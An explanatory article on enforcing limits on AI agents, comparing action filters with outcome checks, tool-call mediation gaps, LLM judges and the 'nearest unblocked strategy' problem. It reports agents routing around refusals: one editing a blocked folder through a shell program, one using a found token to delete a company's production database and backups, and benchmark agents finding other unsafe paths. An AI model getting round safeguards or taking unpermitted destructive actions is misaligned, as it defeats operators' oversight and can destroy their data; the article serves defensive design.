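# Blocking Actions or Checking Outcomes When AI Agents Route Around Limits

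## Actions, outcomes and enforcement layers

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a database client, a file system or an email account, to change things outside the conversation. The people who deploy an agent usually want to prevent some of those changes. They can place software between the agent and its tools to block particular actions, or they can check the state that the actions produce and reject it if it breaks a condition. The two methods have nearly the same effect for an agent with one tool and one way of using it, but they differ when several actions lead to the same result, because an agent blocked from one action can use another.

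### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model emits a structured request, consisting of a tool's name and arguments, but never runs the operation itself. Other software carries it out, which may change a file, a database or a remote service. The result then returns to the model, which requests another operation or stops. The software around the model that runs this cycle is called the *harness*. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the harness's functions include routing tool calls and mediating access to files, the network and the command line.

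The model only requests tool calls, so software can always refuse a call before it runs. Which software can do so depends on who runs the tool. Usually the developer's application runs it and can inspect each call first. But Anthropic's servers run a few tools, including web search and code execution, sometimes several times in a row before the application receives a response, so a check inside the application comes too late for those calls. The model receives only a description of each tool and the result it returns, never the code behind it, and a result can show that a call succeeded but omit other changes the call caused.

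### States, actions and routes

Control theory has a ready notation for this. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, treat a deployed model and its surroundings as a system that moves in steps. At step t the system is in a *state* sₜ, which takes in everything relevant to what happens next: the conversation so far, the files, the rows of the database. The model selects an *action* aₜ, and the state changes according to

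sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

where f stands for the way the environment responds and ξₜ for whatever the agent does not control, such as a customer who places an order at the same moment.

In the agent loop, an *action* is one tool call with its arguments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on runtime safety for agents, includes the arguments in the definition, so a small bank transfer and a large one are different actions even when made with the same tool. An *outcome* is a state that actions produce, or some feature of that state that people care about, such as a paid invoice or an empty customer table. A *route* is a sequence of actions from the present state to a given outcome. Under the equation, f can map many different actions to the same next state, and in ordinary computer systems it often does.

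### Filters and checks

An *enforcement layer* is software outside the agent that can stop, alter or reverse what the agent does. An instruction in the model's prompt does not qualify, however firmly worded. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do, but Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and no instruction changes what those rules allow.

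An *action filter* is a rule or model that allows, refuses or rewrites a proposed action, based on the request and the history before it. Ray's formal version, the gate, is a function that takes the history of effects so far, the proposed action and the scores of any judging models, and returns a decision to allow the action, block it or substitute a different one. The gate needs the history to enforce limits that no single request breaks. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient, which several small payments can together exceed.

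An *outcome check* is a test on the state that actions produce, whether the check observes that state directly, finds it in a trial copy or predicts it. The condition it tests is often an *invariant*, something that must hold in every state the system enters. Ramnauth and colleagues write S for the set of safe states, and from it they derive the set of actions that are admissible in a state s:

A(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S for every possible ξ }

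An action is admissible, and so belongs to A(s), if the next state will be safe whatever the uncontrolled factors turn out to be. A filter that allowed exactly the actions in A(s) would keep the system inside S as reliably as any outcome check, though it would also refuse some actions that would have ended well. But such a filter would need to know f, and it would need a new list for every state, since deleting a table is harmless if the table is a scratch copy but causes permanent loss if it holds the only copy of something. Many practical filters instead use a prewritten list of tool names and patterns. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully knows f or S in practice, so a check on predicted states also relies on approximations.

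Developers write limits on both actions and outcomes. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Software could check compliance with 29 percent of them from a single event, such as one command or one network connection, and another 16 percent from the order of events or the flow of data between them. A filter is well suited to both groups. A further 38 percent concern what files contain, which is closer to a condition on a state. The remaining 17 percent concern reasoning or style, and compliance with them can't be checked from system events. The sample covers only coding projects, so the proportions may well differ for agents that handle payments or customer service.

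### A shop that needs storage

Suppose a shop's server is running out of space, and the operators tell an agent to free some. The agent has separate tools for the database, files and hosting account. The system's designers forgot to specify that customer records must be kept. These records take up a lot of space, and nothing in the task distinguishes them from old logs.

One possible safeguard is an action filter that forbids the database tool's delete call. It would stop the agent from deleting expired shopping baskets that nobody wants, which is a *false block*, the refusal of something permitted. It would also let the agent remove customer records through the file tool or the hosting account, which is a *miss*. Another safeguard is an outcome check, which requires that no record disappear without approval. It compares the records before and after the clean-up and looks for each missing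 one on a list of approved removals. Because the check examines records rather than operations, it applies whichever tool removed them.

The check only partly makes up for the designers' omission, though. It protects customers because its condition happens to cover every record in the database. If the shop had kept its customers' signed contracts as scanned files, the same condition would not have protected those files.

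### What a check reads and when it decides

Comparisons of filters and checks often run two questions together. One is what the mechanism reads, the request or the resulting state. The other is whether it decides before or after the effect *commits*. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, say that a side effect commits when it becomes durable or externally visible, past the point where the software running the agent could automatically discard it. An edit in a private copy commits when the copy replaces the real files. An email commits when it leaves. Chen and colleagues sort existing safeguards by where their decision falls relative to that moment and by which part of the execution they observe. In a simplified form, applied to the shop, that gives four combinations:

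| | Decides before commit | Decides after commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the request** | A deny rule refuses the database tool's delete call | An audit of the request log finds a delete call from the day before |
| **Reads the resulting state** | The clean-up runs on a copy, and a missing record keeps the copy from replacing the original | A monitor counts the records every hour and restores a snapshot if some have gone |

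Claude Code's deny rules belong in the upper left. A rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model can't request it. A narrower rule leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

For the lower left, *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system named EffectMatch. In the paper's example, an application approves one change to an invoice, from *pending* to *paid*, but a database trigger (a stored rule that runs automatically when data change) also adds a notification that nobody approved. The call was permitted and reports success. EffectMatch holds the changes before the database makes them permanent, finds two where only one was approved, and discards both. The researchers also compared EffectMatch with a filter that reads only the submitted database command. The filter rejected the command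 in all nine trials where it contained an unapproved write. When the command stayed the same and triggers added, dropped or altered rows, the filter could not detect the faults, while EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty executions. The researchers planted these faults and specified the approved results by hand, so the trials measure what each mechanism can detect and do not estimate how often such faults occur in a working business.

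A check can also predict an action's outcome before the action is committed, without using a copy. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the shields that roboticists put around learned controllers. A shield is a separate mechanism that forecasts whether a movement would break a constraint and, if so, modifies or overrides it. The accuracy of the forecast limits the reliability of this kind of check.

The mechanisms in the right-hand column act after the effects have happened. The hourly monitor can restore the records if a snapshot exists, but it cannot recall a message that a customer has already received. Some remote services can't hold a change for inspection, so for these EffectMatch also checks the state afterwards. If it finds a mismatch, it stops the work that depends on the result but doesn't undo the change. The log audit doesn't restore anything either, but it can help to find the cause,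 withdraw access or fix a rule. Like every mechanism that reads requests, it misses effects that the requests don't show. In the invoice case, a log of tool calls would show one permitted update but not the notification.

Chen and colleagues generalize the difference between the table's rows. If a harmful history and a harmless one look identical in the part that a mechanism observes, the mechanism cannot reliably tell which effect to let through. The columns involve a trade-off, because waiting to decide provides more evidence but may leave it too late to prevent damage. Staging means trying changes in a copy or holding outgoing effects in a queue until a check has passed. It avoids part of the trade-off for effects that software can hold back.

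Some mechanisms fall between the rows. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates made of small pieces of code that read a tool call's arguments and the current contents of the database before the call runs. Such a gate amounts to a check on a predicted state only if the tool's effect is simple enough to work out from those two inputs, which excludes tools that set off triggers like those in the invoice example. In the benchmark the paper uses, these gates could raise the agent's success rate because they blocked the call that would have silently corrupted the data.

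### One level's outcome is another level's action

It is equally correct to call a file write an outcome or an action. When an agent calls a tool that writes a file, the write is an outcome of the call, but to the operating system it is an action, a program's request, which the system may grant or refuse.

The difference matters in practice because a single tool call can start a script that performs many further operations without sending another request through the harness. Zheng and colleagues point out that filters on tool calls miss those operations. They built ActPlane to apply rules inside the operating system, where each operation appears as a separate event that a rule can block. ActPlane still filters actions, but at a lower level, and it does not inspect what files contain. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule matching a program's name does not cover a different program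 that does the same work, although the second program's file writes and network connections remain visible. It is also hard to distinguish, at the operating system level, a write to the database's file that adds an order from one that removes a customer.

A claim that a mechanism filters actions or checks outcomes is therefore incomplete without a specified level. In the agent loop, that level is the tool call.

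### Routing around without hostility

*Routing around* means reaching a prevented outcome, or nearly the same one, by a route that the enforcement layer does not stop. In the shop, the agent might request the delete call and receive a refusal from the filter. The agent handles the refusal as one more result. The disk is still full and the task is still open, so the agent requests something else that frees space. If that also removes customer records, the agent has routed around the filter, quite possibly with no information that the filter was there to protect those records. The agent needs no hostile intent to do this, because searching for something that works is enough. AI safety researchers call the general problem the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements that fit this pattern on τ-Bench, a test of tool-using agents, where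 the model found other unsafe paths after an enforcement system had blocked the direct violations.

Ray concludes that once a block changes what the agent proposes next, recordings of the agent working without the filter may no longer be enough to predict how well the filter will work.

An incident in April 2026 closely resembles the storage example. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. He said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* adds that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it for the deletion.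 Both articles rely on Crane's account, and the explanation that the agent wrote afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. Strictly, the agent was getting around an error rather than a limit, since by his account nothing restricted what the token could do and no layer refused anything. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A deny rule on a database tool would not have helped PocketOS either, because the call went to the company that hosted the database.

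## How an action filter decides and what reaches it

An action filter blocks an action only if the action reaches it and its rule classes the action as forbidden. A forbidden request can still get through if it takes a form the rule doesn't match. How likely that is depends on how the filter checks requests. Some filters check only the tool's name, others read the arguments or keep a record of earlier calls, and some have a second model score each request.

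### Rules on names, arguments and text

The simplest filter is a list of tool names. An allow list permits only the tools on it, while a deny list permits every tool except those on it. When somebody adds a new tool, an allow list blocks it until a person approves it, but a deny list lets it through.

Claude Code uses both kinds of list, plus ask rules, which leave the decision to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. A developer who denies every command of a cloud provider's client therefore can't allow a single harmless one. This causes some false blocks, but it also means nobody can weaken a deny rule by adding an allow rule later.

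A tool's name reveals little about what a particular call will do, so many rules also test arguments. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can specify one input parameter and a value for it. Claude Code compares the value literally with the text the model sent, before converting that text to any standard form, so a rule that contains a short alias doesn't match a request that contains the full identifier for the same thing. A rule also can't match a parameter that the model leaves out, even if the rule accepts any value. Anthropic doesn't offer allow rules of this kind because one acceptable argument doesn't establish that the whole call is safe, though a single unacceptable one can be reason enough to refuse it.

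Arguments that contain commands are harder to judge. Coding agents do much of their work through a *shell*, a tool that takes a line of text and runs whatever programs the text names. A single tool name then covers nearly everything the computer can do, so the filter has to infer the effect from the text. Before Claude Code compares a line with its rules, it splits the line wherever an operator joins two commands and strips off a fixed set of wrappers, which are programs that just run another command. Then it tests each part. A deny rule applies if any part matches, but a line runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

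Even after this preparation, the text of a command doesn't reliably identify the program that will run, because differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic acknowledges that a rule on commands covers the form that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Its documentation also describes patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments as fragile, giving the example of a rule meant to limit downloads to one website that fails to match several ordinary variations of the request. For limits on files and network access that don't depend on a command's wording, Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can reach.

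Developers who want a finer test can write a *hook*, their own code that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can refuse the call. A hook can parse the command however its author likes, but it can also break. Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a review of the hooks in a project that teaches secure programming. The hooks didn't handle several ways of writing a file's location, and they let actions through if a helper program was missing. Bell Main also quotes Anthropic's documentation, according to which an action goes ahead when a hook fails, unless the developer has configured the hook to block on failure. Engineers call this default failing open. It keeps a faulty hook from halting all work, but any fault may let through an action the hook should have blocked.

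A rule can also work exactly as written and protect the wrong thing. Bell Main's project had two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, each with a folder named *content*. She wrote a rule to forbid edits to the folder in the code repository, but the rule gave the folder's location relative to the current directory. When the agent's session moved to the other repository, the rule applied to the *content* folder there instead. It blocked edits she wanted and left the folder in the code repository unprotected.

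### Rules with memory

Some limits depend on what the agent has already done. To enforce Ray's daily cap on transfers to one recipient, for example, a filter keeps a running total for every combination of recipient and day. Let spent(k, d) be the amount already sent to recipient k on day d, and let c be the cap. When the agent requests a transfer of v, the filter tests whether

spent(k, d) + v ≤ c

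The filter allows a transfer if it would not push the total above the cap, then adds the amount to the total. Otherwise, it refuses the transfer and leaves the total unchanged. With a cap of 100, the filter allows payments of 60 and 30, refuses a third payment of 20, and then allows a payment of 10. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock. An agent that supplied the date itself could start a new total at any time.

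For other rules, the monitor needs to store only one fact. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which is meant to prevent leaks. The monitor has two states. It starts in one that allows every step. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to the other, which forbids sending. Ray's payment assistant has a similar rule that it may send nothing after the user revokes its access.

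A filter with memory still checks only requests, not outcomes. The cap filter adds up the transfers it has allowed and never reads the bank balance. If the bank rejects one of those transfers, the filter's total is too high, and it may refuse a later payment that the cap permits. If a colleague pays the same recipient from another system, the total is too low.

Memory also makes a set of rules harder to check before use. A developer may want to know whether a new rule could ever refuse anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question in all cases if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down and can test whether a counter is at zero. A program can answer it if the counters only go up, each rule compares counters only with fixed numbers, and the rules for one recipient don't depend on another's totals. Such rules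 can still express spending caps, quotas, a requirement to log in before gaining access, and a ban on sending after the user revokes access.

### Which policies a filter can enforce

Schneider wanted to know what any monitor could enforce if it had only the steps of a running program to go on and could stop the program before a forbidden step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. For the exact definition, let P be the set of acceptable executions, let σ be one execution, possibly endless, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P,

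there is a step i such that no continuation of σ[..i] belongs to P

Every violation of a safety property is complete after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. The daily cap is a safety property. If the seventh payment takes the total over the cap, the agent has violated it, whatever it does afterwards. Basin (2012) also classes access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

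The restriction follows because the monitor can base its decision only on what the program has already done. Suppose an execution is unacceptable so far but some continuation would make it acceptable. If the monitor lets the program continue, the program may stop at that point and leave the violation in place. If the monitor stops the program, it may prevent an execution that would have become acceptable. A monitor can avoid both errors only if every unacceptable beginning stays unacceptable however the program continues. Schneider's monitors end the program, whereas a filter on an agent usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue. He found that this extra option does not allow monitors to enforce any more policies.

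Some familiar requirements are not safety properties. One is that nobody should wait forever for a shared resource, because any wait, however long, might still end. A maximum waiting time turns the requirement into a safety property, though a monitor can't enforce a limit in seconds, because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. Another is that a program should reveal nothing about a secret. A single execution can't show whether an output depends on the secret, because that requires knowing what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

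The policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" is also outside the class. However long an agent has gone without confirming a payment, its next action could be the confirmation, so no finite record of its actions violates the policy. Only an endless execution without a confirmation does, but the filter has to decide when the agent requests the payment. Refusing blocks agents that would have confirmed, and the filter can't take the money back if it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes. Ray concludes that no filter deciding before an irreversible payment can enforce this policy.

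A filter can enforce a weaker rule. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer pays a seller for a service, the monitor allows the seller only to provide that service. The seller cannot turn to other business but can still stop and provide nothing. A similar rule for the agent would block all other actions until the agent confirmed the payment, but it would not ensure that the agent ever did so.

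A monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later. When the agent requests a payment, the edit automaton reports success but keeps the payment in a buffer. When the agent requests the confirmation, the automaton releases both. If the agent never requests the confirmation, the payment is never sent. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always satisfies the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves an execution unchanged if that execution already satisfies the policy. In the terms used so far, a sound monitor has no misses and a transparent one has no false blocks.

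Edit automata can meet both requirements for a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that a program can decide whether any given finite sequence is valid. An endless execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. Such an execution keeps returning to points where everything so far is valid, and at each of these points the automaton can empty its buffer. The class includes all safety properties, and it includes the payment policy if one confirmation settles all the payments before it. If each payment needs its own confirmation, payments can overlap so that at least one is always open. The execution may then never reach a point where the buffer can be emptied, even if every payment is eventually confirmed. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty for programs that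 open and close several resources in overlapping pairs.

The method also works only if the monitor can simulate an action that hasn't happened. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this fails. A monitor can't hold back a message while waiting for the reply, because the reply comes only if the message is sent. A payment has the same problem if the confirmation must come from the recipient.

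Ray's main theorem covers filters that can't hold anything back and must decide before each irreversible action. It assumes that the filter has a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the history and the proposed action, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list, and always gets correct answers. A deterministic filter can then enforce a policy with soundness and transparency if and only if the policy is a safety property and the filter's memory and permitted tests are enough to recognize whether the history so far is still acceptable. The theorem excludes a policy that no execution satisfies. To enforce the policy, the filter tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would make it unacceptable. Allowing the filter to substitute another action for a forbidden one doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies, although it can make a refusal less disruptive to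 the agent's task.

In theory, a filter can enforce a spending cap with no misses and no false blocks if its checks are correct and every payment passes through it.

### Models that judge a call

Ordinary code can't reliably check every part of a policy. Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant to email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Code can look up the recipient, but whether the message contains personal information depends on its meaning. For such checks, developers use a model as a judge. In Claude Code's optional auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. In Ray's experiments, the judge receives a description of the proposed action and rates from 0 to 100 how likely the action is to break a policy. The filter blocks the action if the rating reaches a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false blocks.

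Ray treats the choice of threshold as a problem in statistical testing. For any given information about a request, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and the test given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma achieves it. These pairs of rates form a curve that no rule or combination of judges can beat using the same information. More information can move the curve, but an actual judge may still fall well short of it.

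To measure actual judges, Ray used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether tool-using agents can do their work while hostile instructions appear in the data they read. The test set contained 132 strings, of which 97 were user tasks, counted as permitted, and 35 were goals of the hostile instructions, counted as violations. Twenty-three judges scored every string, including small open models, commercial models and models built for the purpose. The strings were instructions rather than full tool calls, so the judges did not see the arguments, earlier actions and tool results that a filter in use would normally have.

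Ray then set each judge's threshold with a method meant to keep the miss rate below a chosen target. The method sorts the scores the judge gave n known violations from lowest to highest. For a target rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. Ray split the data in half 500 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, so a target of .05 gives a position below 1, which rounds down to 0. No score has that position, so the method fell back on blocking everything for all 23 judges. Blocking everything satisfies the target, just as Schneider's theory implies that a monitor never breaks a safety property by ruling out more, but it leaves the agent unable to do anything.

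With a target of .10 the position is 1, so the threshold becomes the lowest score that the judge gave to any violation in that half. A single violation that the judge scores as harmless can therefore lower the threshold. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, as the judge, the filter missed .010 of the violations and blocked .780 of the permitted instructions (95 percent interval .660 to .901). With a target of .20, the same judge missed .138 of the violations, but the statistical upper limit on that figure was .264, so the test could not confirm that the filter met its target.

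The figure of .780 partly reflects the small number of violations, which left the method only extreme thresholds to choose from, so it is not a general measure of how many permitted actions a safe filter must block. Results were very different on a smaller set of 60 labelled tool calls that Ray assembled separately. At the same target of .10, a judge with 7 billion parameters had a miss rate of .064 and a false-block rate of .03, while a judge with 3 billion parameters from the same family had a similar miss rate and a false-block rate of .58. But a hand-picked set of 60 calls is also weak evidence about ordinary use. On the AgentDojo strings, the probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random permitted task ranged from .660 to .858, where .5 would be chance. Larger models did not consistently do better, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no judge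 reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, which scored .813.

A low miss rate per request can still be too high for a long session. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

For β = .01 and H = 20, this is about 18 percent. The formula assumes that the filter's decisions don't affect later requests, but Ray's reruns with a working agent show that they do.

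Another of Ray's experiments tested whether judges use context. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with the same action and the same instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it. In the other it came from a tool's output, which had no such authority. A judge that reads only the action cannot distinguish the two. Given the context as well, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher score in almost every pair, for a result of .967 with ties counted as half. Smaller judges made little or no use of the same context. One with 3 billion parameters reached .561, and one with half a billion stayed at .500, the result expected from guessing.

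Text that helps a judge can also mislead it. Ray added a misleading 16-token passage to the descriptions of the violations and changed nothing else. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by .200 to .600 for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Such a passage would not affect an argument rule that compares a number with a cap, but a judge may recognize a forbidden request in wording that no developer anticipated.

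### What reaches the filter

All of these results assume that the relevant actions pass through the filter, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. Schneider was explicit that this takes a lot of work. His rule against sending after reading a file works only if every way of sending a message counts as a "send" in the rule. A system may have many ways to send messages, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to identify them all.

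Bell Main's agent came across a gap of this kind. After Claude Code refused an edit to the *content* folder, the agent made the same change by running a program through the shell. It told her what it had done, and she did want the edits. According to the documentation she quotes, rules against reading and editing cover the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognizes in the shell, but not a program that opens files itself.

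A sandbox covers that gap. A University of Vermont help page for staff and students who use Claude Code explains that permission rules work inside the Claude Code process, before a tool runs. The operating system's *kernel*, the core that handles every program's access to files and the network, enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox also applies to any further programs that a shell command starts. However, it does not apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which still needs permission rules.

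Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) identify such gaps more systematically in *guardscope*. They list 15 *action paths*, channels through which a model's decision can take effect. (A path carries a single action, whereas a route may include several.) An agent's harness uses a different path when it sends a request to a remote tool server, starts a program on the same machine, hands a task to another agent or schedules a job to run later. They then describe eight system designs, one with no control and seven with controls in different positions, and derive which paths each design checks. Several of the designs use a *gateway*, a program that sits between the harness and the tool servers and inspects the traffic.

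| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Content of each request |
| The same gateway, plus a block on direct network access | 1 | Content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, plus a block on direct network access | 3 | Content of each request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
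| The harness's permission system, plus a gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session and content of each request |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and history of processes |

Whether a control covers a few other paths depends on how the developers connect the parts. For example, when one agent delegates work to another, the control covers the second agent only if that agent uses the same channel for its tool calls or inherits the same settings.

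Five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the kernel control. They are operations that code in the harness's process performs directly, messages to a local program that acts on them or forwards them, jobs left with a scheduler or similar service, background programs that keep running after the tool call returns, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Even a kernel control catches the scheduled jobs only if it monitors the operations they eventually perform. Combining controls above the kernel doesn't help, because none of the five paths crosses any of them. As the table shows, adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives the control more to inspect but covers no additional paths.

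The count of five depends on how Toyoda and colleagues define the paths. Their example of direct operations is Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and changing files. But Anthropic's rules check requests for those tools before the tools run. The category fits better where code inside the harness opens a file or a connection without a separate tool call to check. A developer with a different harness might count fewer or more uncovered paths.

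Toyoda and colleagues also built and measured each design. They replayed a fixed list of 15 actions through a real harness, with no model involved, so that every run contained the same actions. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and software compared this record with the control's log of decisions. An action that took effect without a decision in the log counted as bypassed. In the design that combines the harness's permission system with a gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls on the list. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked.

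For the kernel design, they used ActPlane, the system by Zheng and colleagues that applies rules inside the operating system. It checked and allowed six actions, checked and denied one, and left eight unchecked, including all seven tool calls and one network operation. The table's figure for the kernel is much higher because the derived results include tool calls among the paths that a kernel control can check. The table shows what a control in that position could check, whereas an actual control checks only the kinds of event its developers chose to monitor. The two measured designs were nearly complementary and would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

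The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11, including four of the five that bypass everything above the kernel, are deductions from the designs, not measurements. "Checked" means only that an action passed through a control, not that the control had a sensible rule or reached the right decision. The tests included no agent or attacker looking for gaps. Toyoda and colleagues also classified several dozen existing products and research systems, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system in the kernel group that they ran.

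Here, a filter that covers more actions has less information about each one. A gateway that receives a payment request can read the recipient and the amount, so it can keep the running totals that a daily cap requires. But it never receives a payment that a program makes over its own network connection. A control in the kernel can detect and block that connection, but its record contains only the address, not the content of the message. It can block or allow all contact with the bank, but it can't total the payments.

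## Why blocking an action leaves other routes to the same outcome

Even a filter that checks every action may leave the agent another route to a forbidden outcome. This depends largely on how many routes lead there and how many the filter's author knew about.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, describes the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. He considers a system that ranks its options and picks the best. Its designers object to the top option, X, and add a penalty that they think covers everything wrong with it. The next-best option may then be X′, the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

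His example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. It begins by telling jokes and taking out people's garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points from any plan to do that. The system turns to cocaine. The programmers penalize a list of drugs, and it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise the drug for voluntary use. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage and seems fixed, until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly.

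In Yudkowsky's general version, the system in round i ranks outcomes by a scoring rule Uᵢ, and the best option it can reach is Xᵢ. The programmers reject Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ, which produces a new rule Uᵢ₊₁. The system then chooses something acceptable. But when its range of options grows again, the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is very similar to Xᵢ, with just enough changed to avoid Pᵢ. Good behaviour straight after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch was broad enough, because the system may not yet have found the option that gets around it.

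He expects the pattern to recur under three conditions. One is that the system searches for something that meets a criterion. In the simplest case, it chooses actions for their consequences. If action X was attractive because it led to a goal, similar actions may lead to it too.

Another condition is a *rich* domain. The entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let them easily rule out some event. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, so designers who forbid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract chess or Go, because physical players have options that the game's rules don't mention. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of these options for chess,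 such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or switching pieces while nobody is looking.

The remaining condition is that nobody has given the system an exact definition of a good result. People can't identify every good move in chess, but a chess program has an exact test for a won position, so its designers don't need an endless list of banned moves. Yudkowsky allows for an exception. If a weak early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, banning that move might only lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

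The shop's storage agent meets all three conditions. It searches for a way to free space, it can perform many operations on the database, files and hosting account, and its task leaves out the requirement to keep customer records. Yudkowsky writes mainly about penalties inside a system's own goals, whereas an action filter is outside the agent and doesn't change its goals. This makes little difference to the search, because blocking an option rules it out as effectively as a 100-point penalty does, and both leave similar options available.

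Yudkowsky finds some support for the argument in human behaviour. When a law bans a profitable practice, people often switch to a similar one that barely complies if they expect no penalty for following only the letter of the law. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, quotes an early software case. Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led to using warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of the new designs included a ship that sank itself when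 damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. The directors couldn't foresee what their changes would permit, even though a wargame has far fewer possible actions than a business's servers and all its rules are written down.

### Objections and a proposal to learn from patches

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's entry. He agreed with most of it but read it as an argument against one kind of design, a system that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought that maximizing X while using a makeshift penalty to exclude some bad solutions looked "totally doomed" for many reasons, so people were unlikely to build such a system. He suggested that AI researchers who say the problem isn't real may expect advanced systems not to have explicit goals. Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced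 agents will choose actions by their consequences, or maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected that such agents would. Arbital shows no further reply from Christiano on that point.

Christiano's objection has some force for agents built on language models, since these don't contain a formula for the goal that a programmer could patch. Even so, a filter can produce the same pattern. The developers give the agent a task, the agent tries things until one works, and the filter blocks some of the things it could try. That is enough to meet Yudkowsky's condition about search. An agent doesn't meet the condition if it stops at a refusal, or if it works out what the refusal was meant to protect and respects that.

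Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes building systems that treat patches, or added prohibitions, as examples of the general behaviour they are meant to prevent. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the list of forbidden colours grows. Armstrong would have the robot learn from these patches not to break vases of any colour. Even a single patch requires some generalisation, because it has to apply to white vases in every location and lighting condition. He leaves open whether a system could go much further and infer, from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings", that it shouldn't imprison small children.

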